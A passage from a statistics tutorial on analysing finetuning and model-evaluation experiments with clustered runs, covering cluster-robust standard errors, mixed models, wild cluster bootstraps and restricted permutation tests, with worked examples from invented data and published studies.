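3. **Add a control that cannot show the effect.** For a claim about a model's internals, the control could be a simple classifier trained on the same finetuning data. Its accuracy depends on how difficult the rule is but not on anything inside the language model. If the probe score predicts the classifier's accuracy as well as it predicts the finetuned model's behaviour, difficulty is a likely explanation for both correlations. Before relying on a control that shows nothing, check that its result varies with difficulty strongly enough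 to have revealed the problem.

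## Cluster-robust standard errors and mixed models

Averaging to one point per rule set works well when every rule set has the same number of runs and a single probe score. In many finetuning studies, however, rule sets have different numbers of runs, the internal measure varies from run to run, or the same rule sets are used with several base models. The analyst can then keep every run in the regression and change how the regression accounts for dependence between runs.

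Two common methods account for dependence between runs. A *cluster-robust standard error* allows any dependence within clusters but assumes that the clusters are independent of each other. It changes the standard error but does not change the slope. A *mixed model* is a regression with random terms for groups such as base models and rule sets, and it can change the slope as well. With either method, testing for a zero slope also tests for a zero correlation.

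| | Cluster-robust standard error | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Same as in the ordinary regression | Gives more weight to more informative runs and groups |
| Dependence within a group | Any pattern | Only patterns that the random terms can produce |
| Other main assumption | Many clusters, none of them dominant | Normal random terms, unrelated to x |
| Typical failure | Standard error too small with few or very unequal clusters | Standard error too small if a random slope is missing or a variance estimate falls to zero |

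### Building the sandwich

The true variance of the slope is a double sum over pairs of runs, which multiplies the x deviations of each pair by the covariance of their errors. The analyst doesn't know these covariances. The cluster-robust method sets them to zero for runs from different clusters. For two runs in the same cluster, it uses the product of their residuals instead. The sum over all pairs in cluster g is then a square:

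s_g = Σ (xᵢ − x̄) · êᵢ, summed over the runs i in cluster g

Var(b) = (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_G²) / Sxx²

Here êᵢ is the residual of run i, G is the number of clusters, and s_g is the *score* of cluster g. A single product of residuals is a very poor estimate of a covariance, but the estimation errors average out over many clusters. With several predictors, the formula becomes (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ s_g s_gᵀ) (XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of predictors. Statisticians call it the *sandwich* because the scores lie between two copies of the same matrix.

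In the invented dataset, the four runs on each rule set share the same x, so the rule set's score is 4x times their average residual.

| Rule set | x | Average residual | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −0.14 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| B | −3 | 2.11 | −25.4 | 643.7 |
| C | −1 | −3.63 | 14.5 | 210.7 |
| D | 1 | 2.63 | 10.5 | 110.6 |
| E | 3 | −2.11 | −25.4 | 643.7 |
| F | 5 | 1.14 | 22.9 | 522.4 |

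The squares sum to 2,139, so the standard error is √2139 / 280 = 0.165. The slope of 0.371 gives t = 2.25, and the normal curve gives p = 0.025. These are close to the naive standard error of 0.154 and p-value of 0.024. Using the six averages gave a standard error of 0.329 and p = 0.32.

The problem is most extreme if an analyst clusters by base model, because all 24 runs start from the same one and so form a single cluster. The best-fitting line always balances the residuals so that the six scores add up to exactly zero. The sandwich estimator would then give a standard error of zero.

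### Why six rule sets are too few

With six clusters the same problem is milder. Because the line is fitted to the data, the residuals tend to be smaller than the true errors, especially at the ends of the x range. *Leverage* measures how strongly a cluster pulls the line toward itself. For these rule sets it is 1/6 + x²/70, which gives 0.52 for A and F, 0.30 for B and E, and 0.18 for C and D. For A and F, the squared average residual is on average only 1 − 0.52 = 48% of the squared error, and these two rule sets also have the greatest weight in the sum. If the errors are equally variable in every rule set, the sandwich estimate therefore averages only 54% of the true variance.

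The second problem is using the normal curve, which is appropriate only when the standard error is nearly exact. A standard error based on six scores varies a lot from study to study, and whenever it happens to be small, t is large.

Several corrections exist. Econometricians usually label them CV1, CV2 and CV3, and other fields write CR1, CR2 and CR3.

- **CR1** multiplies the variance by G(n − 1) / ((G − 1)(n − k)), where k is the number of coefficients. Here the factor is (6 × 23) / (5 × 22) = 1.25, and the standard error becomes 0.185. *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes this as by far the most widely used version. Software usually pairs it with a t-distribution on G − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.10.
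- **CR2** corrects each cluster for its own leverage. In this dataset that means dividing each score by √(1 − leverage), and the standard error is 0.206.
- **CR3** divides by 1 − leverage itself, which gives 0.263. Some definitions also multiply the variance by (G − 1)/G, which gives 0.240. Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, list both versions, so a paper should state which one it used.

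CR3 is also a *jackknife*, a method that measures uncertainty by leaving out one cluster at a time. Leaving out each rule set from A to F in turn gives slopes of 0.35, 0.50, 0.31, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.20. The squared differences between these slopes and the full slope of 0.371 add up to the unscaled CR3 variance. The six slopes are also worth reporting because dropping F alone almost halves the slope.

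CR2 removes the bias if the analyst's working assumption about the errors is right, but its standard error still varies from study to study. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2016), in *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing*, pair it with *Satterthwaite degrees of freedom*. These depend on how variable the variance estimate is:

df = 2 × (mean of the variance estimate)² / (variance of the variance estimate)

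A very stable estimate has many degrees of freedom. The estimate for the 24 runs has only 2.4, because it depends mostly on A and F.

The table compares the versions. The last two columns apply to any study with these six x values, no true relation, and normal errors with the same variance in every rule set.

| Method | Standard error | Reference distribution | p | Average variance estimate, as a share of the true variance | False-positive rate |
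|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected sandwich | 0.165 | Normal | 0.025 | 54% | 25% |
| CR1 | 0.185 | t, 5 df | 0.10 | 68% | 12% |
| CR2 | 0.206 | t, 5 df | 0.13 | 100% | 9% |
| CR2 | 0.206 | t, 2.4 df | 0.19 | 100% | 4% |
| CR3, scaled | 0.240 | t, 5 df | 0.18 | 158% | 6% |
| CR3, unscaled | 0.263 | t, 5 df | 0.22 | 190% | 4% |
| Six averages | 0.329 | t, 4 df | 0.32 | 100% | 5% |

With the uncorrected sandwich estimator, one study in four would find an effect that doesn't exist. CR2 with 5 degrees of freedom still gives too many false positives, even though its variance estimate is right on average.

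All the robust standard errors are below 0.329 because A and F, which get the most weight, lie close to the line. Six points are too few to tell whether this is luck or whether rule sets at the extremes of x really have less scatter. If the difference in scatter is real, the robust methods correctly account for it, but if it is luck, the test on averages is better because it pools the scatter of all six rule sets.

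### The wild cluster bootstrap

The *wild cluster bootstrap* replaces the t-distribution with one built from the data. Its most common version works as follows:

1. Fit the regression with the slope fixed at zero and keep the residuals. In the invented dataset the overall mean is zero, so the residuals are the y values themselves.
2. Toss a coin for each rule set. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of all four residuals on that rule set.
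3. Add the residuals back to the mean to get artificial data, and compute the slope and its cluster-robust t.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t values at least as far from zero as the real one.

All runs on a rule set change sign together, so the artificial data keep the dependence within rule sets but have no systematic relation to x. The artificial standard errors also tend to be too small, like the real one, so comparing the real result with the artificial ones is fairer than comparing it with the normal curve.

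Six coin flips have 64 possible outcomes, and reversing all six gives the same absolute t, so there are 32 values to compare. The real t of 2.25 is one of them, and six others are larger, so p = 7/32 = 0.22. The p-value can't fall below 1/32, or 0.031, however strong the effect is. Pesaran and Xie note that a 2023 paper by Matthew Webb recommends a different method for twelve or fewer clusters, which draws each multiplier from six values instead of just +1 and −1 and so gives a much finer scale of p-values.

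Some versions keep the estimated slope when generating the artificial data in step 1, but *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) reports that this generally works less well than fixing the slope at zero.

### When many clusters are still too few

No fixed number of clusters guarantees that these methods are reliable. *Cluster-Robust Inference* reports that CR1 with G − 1 degrees of freedom can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, but unreliable with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. In one simulation with half the observations in a single cluster, the false-positive rate approached 50% as the number of clusters rose to 201.

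Pesaran and Xie give an example with ten clusters in the treated group, nine with 20 observations each and one with 200. If the errors within each treated cluster have a correlation of 0.3, this group's part of the sandwich estimate is 65% too small on average. If only the nine small clusters have correlated errors, it is 12% too large on average. In a finetuning study, the large cluster could be a pilot rule set for which the researchers trained ten times as many seeds as for any other.

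A predictor with two values needs many clusters for each value. Suppose researchers compare rule sets that contain a harmful instruction with rule sets that don't. If only two contain one, adding a hundred harmless rule sets barely helps, because the average for the harmful ones still comes from only two rule sets.

Subtracting each rule set's average, as in a within-group analysis, doesn't remove the need for cluster-robust standard errors. For example, if a misleading phrase in the training documents matters more at a high learning rate, runs with a high learning rate remain alike after the subtraction.

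Researchers can check a method on their own data with a *placebo regression*. They replace the probe score with a random number, drawn once per rule set, and test it against behaviour. If they repeat this several thousand times with new random numbers, about 5% of the p-values should be below 0.05. A much higher share means the standard errors are too small for this design.

### Clustering by base model and by rule set

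When a study crosses base models with rule sets, two runs can be related through either one. Two-way clustering computes three variances and combines them:

V = V(base model) + V(rule set) − V(combination)

The first term includes every pair of runs that share a base model, and the second includes every pair that share a rule set. Pairs that share both are counted twice, so the third term subtracts them once. For example, if the three standard errors are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08, the variance is 0.0100 + 0.0144 − 0.0064 = 0.0180, and the two-way standard error is 0.134.

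Clustering only by combination of base model and rule set would give a standard error of 0.08, which is too small if runs that share only a base model or only a rule set have correlated errors.

Subtracting the third term can produce a negative variance when the estimates are noisy. One remedy is to leave that term out, which gives a larger standard error, here 0.156.

According to *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024), two-way clustering is justified when researchers sampled clusters in both dimensions, assigned the treatment by cluster in both, or sampled in one and assigned in the other. A study of a correlation that should hold for new base models and rule sets meets the first condition, at least if the analyst accepts the ones studied as samples from larger populations.

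The usual two-way clustered test has one fewer degree of freedom than the number of clusters in the smaller dimension. With four base models and ten rule sets, that is three degrees of freedom, so |t| must exceed 3.18 for significance at the 5% level. According to *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022), the test can be seriously unreliable when either dimension has few clusters, so even this threshold may be too low. Four base models are too few for the two-way formula, however many rule sets there are.

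### Random intercepts

A mixed model describes where the dependence comes from. For run k on base model i and rule set j, the simplest version is

y_ijk = β₀ + β₁·x_ijk + u_i + v_j + e_ijk

The crossed *random intercepts* are u_i, which raises or lowers all runs on base model i by the same amount, and v_j, which does the same for all runs on rule set j. The error of a single run is e_ijk. The model treats each of the three as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates its variance.

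If the study has several seeds per combination, the model also needs a term w_ij for the combination. Without it, the seeds count as separate evidence about a probe score they share.

*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) recommends mixed models for replicated training runs. The estimated variances show which sources of randomness matter most. The paper tests an effect with a *likelihood-ratio test*, which compares how probable the data are under the model fitted with and without that effect.

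Adding random intercepts can change a test statistic considerably. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the advice of three AI assistants on ten personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more individualist than the surveys by 0.89 points on a five-point scale. A t-test that treated its 280 answers as independent gave t = 10.80. Models with random intercepts for dilemmas, countries and their combinations gave test statistics between 3.86 and 6.81. For the lowest of these, the standard error is 2.8 times as large as in the t-test. The difference remains significant even under a stricter comparison of 3.86 with a t-distribution on 9 degrees of freedom, which gives p of about 0.004.

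The invented dataset has only one base model, so the mixed model needs only v_j. With the earlier variance estimates, the average of four runs has an error variance of 7.25 + 1.33/4 = 7.59, the same as in the analysis of averages. Each of the six rule sets has four runs and a single value of x, so the mixed model weights their averages equally. It therefore gives the same slope, standard error and p-value (0.32, with 4 degrees of freedom) as the analysis of averages. The two methods differ when the design is unbalanced, because the mixed model gives more weight to the more precise averages.

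### Random slopes

Random intercepts allow groups to differ in their average behaviour, but the relation between x and y may also differ. A probe could predict behaviour well in one base model and badly in another. *Random slopes* add this possibility:

y_ijk = β₀ + (β₁ + a_i + c_j)·x_ijk + u_i + v_j + e_ijk

Here a_i is the difference between the slope in base model i and the average slope β₁, and c_j is the corresponding difference for rule set j.

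Suppose a study has four base models with 30 runs each, and ignore rule sets for the moment. Within each base model, x has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have one of 0.5. The true slopes vary between base models with a standard deviation of 0.3, around an average of zero. The estimated average slope then has the variance

0.3² / 4 + 0.5² / 120 = 0.0225 + 0.0021 = 0.0246

and so a standard error of 0.157. The first part depends only on the number of base models, so more runs can't reduce it. A model with random intercepts but no random slopes leaves that part out and reports a standard error of about 0.05. It would find a significant slope in about half of such studies, although the average slope is zero.

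This happens when several runs share an effect specific to their base model. The 30 runs on one base model agree with each other, and the model without random slopes treats that agreement as evidence about base models in general. Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily made this argument for psychology experiments in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013), and advised researchers to include every random slope the design allows. Later critics replied that this reduces statistical power when the slopes hardly vary. For a claim about new base models, omitting a slope is usually the larger risk, because it can produce false positives, while the critics' objection concerns only missed effects.

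A group can have its own slope only if x varies within it. In the 24-run dataset, x is constant within each rule set, so the model can't include c_j. The dataset also has only one base model, which provides no information about a_i. A cluster-robust standard error needs no extra term for slope differences, because they appear in the residuals and therefore in the scores.

### Separating the within and between slopes

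The models so far assume that x has the same slope within rule sets as between them. The second version of the invented dataset, which has a separate probe score for every finetuned model, violates this assumption. The slope is 104/280 = 0.37 between rule sets and −24/48 = −0.50 within them.

A random-intercept model with a single slope gives a slope of about −0.45. This estimate is close to the within-group slope, which is determined more precisely because runs on the same rule set differ little from each other. Using the estimate to predict the correlation across new rule sets would give the wrong sign.

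The solution is to add each rule set's average x̄_j as a second predictor:

y_jk = β₀ + β_W·(x_jk − x̄_j) + β_B·x̄_j + v_j + e_jk

This gives both slopes and a separate test of each, with the same p-values as the two correlations (0.0007 within rule sets and 0.32 between them). If the analyst enters x_jk itself instead of the deviation, the coefficient of x̄_j is the difference between the two slopes, here 0.87, and testing it shows whether one slope is enough.

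The split also helps when a confounder such as rule difficulty affects both measures. A random-intercept model with a single slope assumes that v_j is unrelated to x. The confounder violates this assumption and biases the slope. After the split, the confounder biases only the between slope.

### Singular fits, degrees of freedom and priors

Mixed models need enough groups to estimate the variance between groups. With few groups, the estimate can be exactly zero, which software reports as a *singular fit*. Suppose the true ICC is 0.2 in a study with six rule sets, four runs on each, and one probe score per rule set. The estimated variance between rule sets will be zero in 26% of such studies. The random intercept then has no effect, and the model treats all 24 runs as independent.

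A singular fit doesn't show that the groups are alike. Simplifying the random slopes may be reasonable, but removing the only term for rule sets because its estimated variance is zero brings back the naive p-value. Averaging the data within each rule set avoids this problem.

The p-value also depends on the reference distribution. For the 24 runs, a likelihood-ratio test of the slope gives p = 0.20 with its usual large-sample approximation. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives 0.26 with the normal distribution and the correct 0.32 with the t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. In more complicated designs, where counting groups is not enough to find the degrees of freedom, the *Kenward–Roger* method approximates them. It also enlarges the standard error to allow for uncertainty in the estimated variances. In this balanced dataset it gives exactly 4 degrees of freedom.

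A Bayesian mixed model adds a *prior*, a distribution over the values of the between-group variation that are plausible before seeing the data. The prior keeps the estimate of this variation from falling to zero, and the result is an average over many plausible values instead of one. The data largely determine the answer when there are 50 groups, but the prior can determine it when there are only three, so the analyst should then repeat the analysis with other priors.

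### Six speech models from three families

Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues faced this problem in *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), a study of text-to-speech models. These models often lose count when a text repeats a word many times. The researchers paired each repetitive sentence with a control of the same length that had no immediate repetitions. For six or more repetitions, the models produced exactly the right number in 18.2% of the repetitive sentences, compared with 94.3% of the controls.

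The data came from six checkpoints (versions of a model), but three belonged to one family, two to another and one to a third. Borodin and colleagues estimated the gap between controls and repetitive sentences in several ways. Their main mixed model had crossed random intercepts and a random slope that let the size of the gap vary between families.

| Method | Clusters | Gap in points | 95% interval |
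|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed model, normal curve | 3 families | 76.4 | 71.9 to 80.9 |
| Mixed model, t with 2 df | 3 families | 76.4 | 66.6 to 86.3 |
| Ordinary regression, clustered by family | 3 families | 76.2 | 68.7 to 83.7 |
| Ordinary regression, clustered by checkpoint | 6 checkpoints | 76.2 | 63.2 to 89.2 |
| Averages per family, t with 2 df | 3 families | 75.4 | 65.6 to 85.2 |

They rejected the first interval on the grounds that three families give little information about how much the gap varies between families, so the model underestimates that variation. Using the normal curve seems to have been the bigger problem. The first two rows share a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the three family averages (78.9, 76.1 and 71.1) also give 2.3. The intervals differ because the multiplier is 1.96 for the normal curve and 4.30 for a t distribution with two degrees of freedom.

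The two cluster-robust rows show how misleading three clusters can be. Clustering by family should allow for more dependence than clustering by checkpoint, yet its standard error is 1.7 points instead of 5.1. The second family explains much of this. Its two checkpoints have gaps of 92.2 and 60.0, one far above the average and one far below, so their deviations nearly cancel when the formula adds them up. Borodin and colleagues sensibly quote the widest interval, which comes from clustering by checkpoint. (Their main table labels it as a mixed-effects result.)

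They also fitted a Bayesian model with separate terms for families and for checkpoints within families, and used it to predict the gap for a new family. The prior specified how much families and checkpoints might vary.

| Width of the prior | Predicted gap for a new family | 95% interval | Probability of a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.7 | 26.6 to 90.9 | more than 0.999 |
| 1.0 (main analysis) | 65.3 | 5.9 to 93.3 | 0.996 |
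| 3.0 | 52.3 | −1.6 to 96.1 | 0.956 |

The gap in the three observed families is large under every prior. Under the widest prior, a new family has about a 4% probability of showing no gap or a reversed one. Any claim of 95% certainty that the effect extends to other families therefore depends on an assumption that can't be tested with only three families.

Borodin and colleagues therefore fixed their analysis and prediction before testing a fourth family. Its gap was 64.4 points, less than one point from the prediction. The interval was 87 points wide, so such a close match is mostly luck, but a fourth large gap is more convincing than any choice of prior. They also tested two models that don't generate speech piece by piece. One had a gap of 60.0 points and the other had none (−6.7), so there was some reason for the wide prior's uncertainty about new architectures.

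The gap in this study is so large that every method detects it. A typical correlation between an internal measure and behaviour is much weaker. With three families of base models and a t-threshold of 4.30, most such correlations would not be significant even if they were real.

### Which method suits which design

The numbers of clusters in this table are rough guides, because unequal clusters can make any of them too optimistic.

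| Clusters | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more of similar size, one grouping | CR1 or CR3 with G − 1 degrees of freedom, or a mixed model | Missing random slopes in the mixed model |
| About 10 to 50, one grouping | CR2 with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom or CR3, checked with the wild cluster bootstrap; or a mixed model with Kenward–Roger | CR1 gives too many false positives |
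| Fewer than 10, x constant within clusters | Averages with G − 2 degrees of freedom | Low power |
| Fewer than 10, x varies within clusters | Mixed model with separate within and between slopes, and Kenward–Roger | Singular fits; very uncertain between slope |
| One or two very large clusters | CR3 and the slope without each cluster in turn | The large cluster decides the result |
| Base models crossed with rule sets, at least 10 to 20 of each | Two-way clustering, or crossed random intercepts and slopes | Negative variance estimates; models that fail to converge |
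| Two to five base models crossed with many rule sets | A separate intercept and slope for each base model, clustered by rule set | The claim covers only these base models |
| The same design, with a claim about new base models | Bayesian mixed model under several priors, or more base models | The prior decides the result |
| One base model | Any of the one-grouping methods, applied to rule sets | No information about other base models |

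## Permutation tests and bootstraps that respect the groups

For the six rule sets, the cluster-robust methods gave p-values from 0.025 to 0.22, depending on the correction and the reference distribution. A permutation test instead builds its reference distribution from the data, by repeatedly shuffling the behavioural scores relative to the probe scores and recomputing the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. It is difficult to decide which shuffles to allow.

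### Exchangeability

A permutation test requires data that are *exchangeable* under the null hypothesis. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) defines this as having a joint probability distribution that stays the same when the values are reordered. Exchangeable values can be dependent, for example when they are all equally correlated with each other. But if runs on the same rule set resemble each other more than runs on different rule sets, single runs are not exchangeable across rule sets.

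Shuffling the 24 runs of the invented dataset individually gives a p-value of about 0.025, almost the same as the naive 0.024. Each shuffle scatters a rule set's four similar scores across the dataset, so the shuffled data have no clusters. Chance correlations among 24 such points have a standard deviation of 1/√23 = 0.21, but if the four scores always move together, the standard deviation is 0.42. The observed correlation of 0.458 is 2.2 standard deviations from zero using 0.21, but only 1.1 using 0.42.

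A *restricted permutation* test uses only shuffles that preserve the dependence in the data. In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) compared it with free shuffling on simulated data from nine families, each with two identical twins and two other siblings. When the predictor and the errors were both strongly correlated within families, free shuffling gave 10.4% false positives at the 5% level and restricted shuffling gave 5.0%. Free shuffling was accurate when only one of the two was correlated within families, as the Moulton factor implies.

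They also looked for correlations between body size and the thickness or area of the cortex in the Human Connectome Project, a brain-imaging study with many twins and siblings. With free shuffling, they found a few small significant regions, but none remained significant when the shuffles respected the families.

### When x is constant within rule sets

If all runs on a rule set share one probe score, the analyst moves whole rule sets:

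1. Average y within each rule set and correlate the averages with x. In the invented dataset, r = 0.49.
2. Assign the six averages to the six probe scores in every possible order. There are 6! = 720 orders, including the real one.
3. Count the orders in which r is at least 0.49 in absolute value, and divide by 720.

The count is 236, so p = 236/720 = 0.33. The t-test on the same six averages gave 0.32, but it assumes normal errors. Moving the four scores of each rule set as a block, without averaging them, also gives 0.33, because every rule set has four runs.

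Two blocks can be swapped only if they have the same size and the same pattern of dependence within them. If rule sets have different numbers of runs, the analyst can shuffle only among rule sets of equal size. Shuffling all the rule-set averages is a good approximation when the ICC is high.

### When x varies within rule sets

With a separate probe score for each finetuned model, the analyst can test the relation among runs on the same rule set:

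1. Subtract each rule set's averages from its x and y values.
2. Shuffle the y deviations among the runs of each rule set, separately for every rule set.
3. Recompute the within-group correlation and compare it with the real one.

In the second version of the invented dataset, this correlation is −0.71. Each rule set has x deviations of −2, 0, 0 and 2 and y deviations of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so it contributes −4, 0 or 4 to Sxy, each in a third of the shuffles. The real contribution is −4 in all six rule sets. A shuffle gives −4 in all six with probability (1/3)⁶ = 1/729, and 4 in all six is equally likely, so p = 2/729 ≈ 0.003. The t-formula gave 0.0007, but it assumes normal errors, and these y deviations take only two values.

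Step 1 is essential because shuffling within rule sets doesn't change their averages. The between-rule-set part of Sxy therefore stays at 104 in every shuffle, and the overall correlation of the 24 runs can only vary between 0.33 and 0.52. The observed correlation is 0.33, the weakest possible, so a test based on the overall correlation would give p = 1.

If the regression includes additional predictors, the analyst can shuffle residuals within clusters. According to *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019), this is valid in large samples if the predictors are centred within each cluster, even when the number of clusters is fixed.

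Shuffling within a rule set is also valid only if the runs in it are exchangeable. If the four runs use four different learning rates, and a high rate makes scores more variable, the runs are not exchangeable.

For the relation between rule sets, the analyst again shuffles the six averages, and p is still 0.33. The analyst can also move whole blocks and shuffle inside them in one test. In a simulation with five blocks of three, Winkler and colleagues found that this detected a real effect 47% of the time, compared with 38% for moving blocks alone and 35% for shuffling inside them alone. But the combined test's null hypothesis is that there is no relation at either level, so a small p-value doesn't show which level the relation is at.

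### When base models and rule sets are crossed

In the earlier design with four base models and ten rule sets, the average scores form a grid with one row per base model and one column per rule set. Scores in the same column share the rule set's difficulty, and scores in the same row share a base model, so a valid shuffle keeps both connections.

| Shuffle of the behavioural scores | Possible orders | Validity |
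|---|---|---|
| Reorder the columns, in the same way for every row | 10! = 3.6 million | Valid for a claim about rule sets on these base models |
| Reorder the rows, in the same way for every column | 4! = 24 | Valid for a claim about differences between base models on these rule sets |
| Reorder each row separately | (10!)⁴ | Invalid if runs on the same rule set have similar errors |
| Shuffle all 40 cells | 40! | Invalid if sharing a base model or a rule set makes errors alike |

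The analyst subtracts each row's average from x and y before reordering columns, for the same reason as in step 1. If the rows are being reordered instead, the analyst subtracts the column averages first.

Reordering both rows and columns gives 87 million arrangements, but it tests the null hypothesis that x and y are unrelated throughout the grid, not a claim about new base models. A strong relation in these four base models can produce a very small p-value even if the relation would be reversed in a fifth.

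Another option is to subtract both row and column averages and shuffle the residuals. This tests the narrower question of whether a base model in which a rule set is unusually easy to read also learns that rule set unusually well. According to *Blocked Cross-Validation* (2023), several proposed methods for blocked experiments reduce to shuffling such residuals when the design is balanced. But the residuals are only approximately exchangeable, because they sum to zero in each row and column.

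Inventing other restrictions is risky. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) includes an example in which arbitrary limits on the shuffles produce far too many false positives, even though the data are fully exchangeable. Suppose two rule sets can swap places only if their training sets differ by at most 500 examples. Rule sets with 1,000 and 1,400 examples can swap, as can those with 1,400 and 1,800, but two such swaps in a row can produce a shuffle that breaks the limit. Sorting the rule sets into fixed bands by training set size and shuffling within each band avoids the problem, because any sequence of allowed shuffles is then also allowed.

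### The smallest p-value a design allows

A permutation p-value is the fraction of possible arrangements that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, so it can't be small when there are few clusters. Four clusters with no tied values can be ordered in 24 ways. Even if x ranks the clusters perfectly, the reversed order is equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/24 = 0.083. With five clusters it is 2/120 = 0.017.

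*Sign flipping* has a similar limit. It tests whether the average of several cluster-level numbers is zero, for example the slopes found in each base model. The analyst reverses the sign of every possible subset of the numbers and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The numbers must be independent and symmetrically distributed around zero under the null hypothesis, but they can have different variances. (The wild cluster bootstrap flips signs in much the same way.)

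| Clusters | Smallest two-sided p from shuffling | Smallest two-sided p from sign flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 2/24 = 0.083 | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| 5 | 2/120 = 0.017 | 2/32 = 0.063 |
| 6 | 2/720 = 0.003 | 2/64 = 0.031 |

The p-values for shuffling assume that the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided one. If an analyst counts absolute correlations instead and the data values are unevenly spaced, the reverse of the most extreme order can give a slightly weaker correlation. The smallest p-value for four clusters is then 1/24 = 0.042, but the test can reach it in only one direction.

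A study with three or four base models therefore can't use either test to support a claim about new base models at the 5% level, however strong its results. A t-test on four points can reach that level, but it assumes normal scatter, and four points are too few to check that. The researchers can limit the claim to the base models they used and shuffle rule sets, or report the correlation in each base model without a p-value for base models in general. To test a general claim, they need at least five base models if x is a property of the base model, and at least six if they flip the signs of slopes.

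Large designs have the opposite problem. Ten rule sets have 3.6 million orders, so the analyst usually draws a random sample of B shuffles. If b of them are at least as extreme as the real data, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The added ones count the real arrangement, which is one of the possible orders. Without them, the p-value could be zero. *Channel-Specific Stimulus Sensitivity, Reliability, and Complementarity of Multimodal Wearable Sensing*, a 2026 study of responses to twenty video clips, applies the formula to 9,999 random reassignments of content labels to clip averages. With that many shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, and a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002 from random sampling.

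### What a bootstrap should resample

A permutation test removes any relation between x and y to show what chance alone would produce. A *bootstrap* keeps the relation and estimates how much it would vary in new data. The analyst draws observations from the dataset with replacement, recomputes the result, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

The *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole rule sets. For the invented dataset, each resample draws six rule sets from A to F with replacement and includes all four runs of each, so a rule set may appear more than once or not at all. Mehri and Schütze used this method when they resampled their 70 relations.

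The *hierarchical bootstrap* adds a second stage, drawing runs with replacement within each chosen rule set. The average of a rule set already contains the noise from its seeds, and the second stage adds some of that noise again. In the invented dataset, this increases the variance of a rule-set average by only 3%. If the variance were 0.5 between rule sets and 8 within them, the increase would be 60%, and the intervals would be much too wide.

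Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, proposed the *Multi-Bootstrap* for models with different pretraining seeds that answer the same test items. It resamples pretraining seeds and test items separately, both with replacement. If a pretrained model has several finetuning seeds, the method averages over them instead of resampling them.

They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in models that work out whom a pronoun refers to. One method trains the model briefly on sentences with swapped pronouns after ordinary pretraining, and the other uses such sentences throughout pretraining. The bias score measures how closely a model's gender associations for 60 occupations follow US employment statistics. With 25 pretraining seeds per method, the score was 0.256 for the brief training and 0.192 for training with swapped pronouns throughout.

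| What they resampled | Difference in bias score | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

The p-value of 0.005 supports a claim about new seeds tested on the same 60 occupations. Clark's argument about word lists implies that 0.132 is the relevant p-value for a claim about bias in general.

Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are very few clusters. Suppose a study averages a score over three base models. The bootstrap draws the lowest-scoring model all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the 95% interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are symmetrically distributed around the true average, all three fall on the same side of it in a quarter of studies, so the interval contains the true average only 75%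 of the time.

A resampled average cannot lie outside the range of the observed cluster averages, so the percentile bootstrap interval misses the true value at least 12.5% of the time with four clusters and at least 6.25% with five. With six normally distributed cluster averages, the interval is about 30% shorter than the one from the t-distribution and contains the true value about 87% of the time. Resampling slightly underestimates the variance, and the percentile method does not account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

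A further problem for correlations is that about 2% of the resamples of six rule sets contain only two distinct rule sets. A line through two averages always fits perfectly, so these resamples give a correlation of 1 or −1 regardless of the strength of the real relation, or an undefined correlation if the averages are tied.

### Eight code files, three repeats each

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four AI systems for reviewing code on eight files, each with a planted defect. Each system reviewed every file three times, and Kwon recorded whether it named the defect. Three of the systems were versions of Kwon's pipeline, which uses two language models. One version made a single pass. In the other two, the models revised their findings in a second pass, either with or without seeing each other's list. The fourth system was an external tool.

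Kwon first used Fisher's exact test, which treated the 24 reviews by each system as independent. But each system reviewed the same eight files three times, and all three reviews agreed in 21 of the 32 combinations of file and system. Kwon then calculated the difference between systems in the number of successful reviews for each file, and flipped the signs of the eight differences in all 256 possible ways.

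| Comparison | Defects found, of 24 | p with 24 independent reviews | p with eight files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes (lists hidden) and one pass | 22 and 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
| Two passes (lists shared) and external tool | 18 and 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 |
| Two passes (lists shared) and one pass | 18 and 14 | 0.359 | 0.500 |
| Two passes (lists hidden) and two passes (lists shared) | 22 and 18 | 0.245 | 0.500 |

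For the first comparison, the differences are 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Flipping the sign of a zero has no effect, so only five of the files affect p. All five favour the two-pass version, but p is still 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five files. Kwon rightly concludes that the design could not show an effect, not that there is none. Kwon recommends 12 to 25 files next time instead of more repeats.

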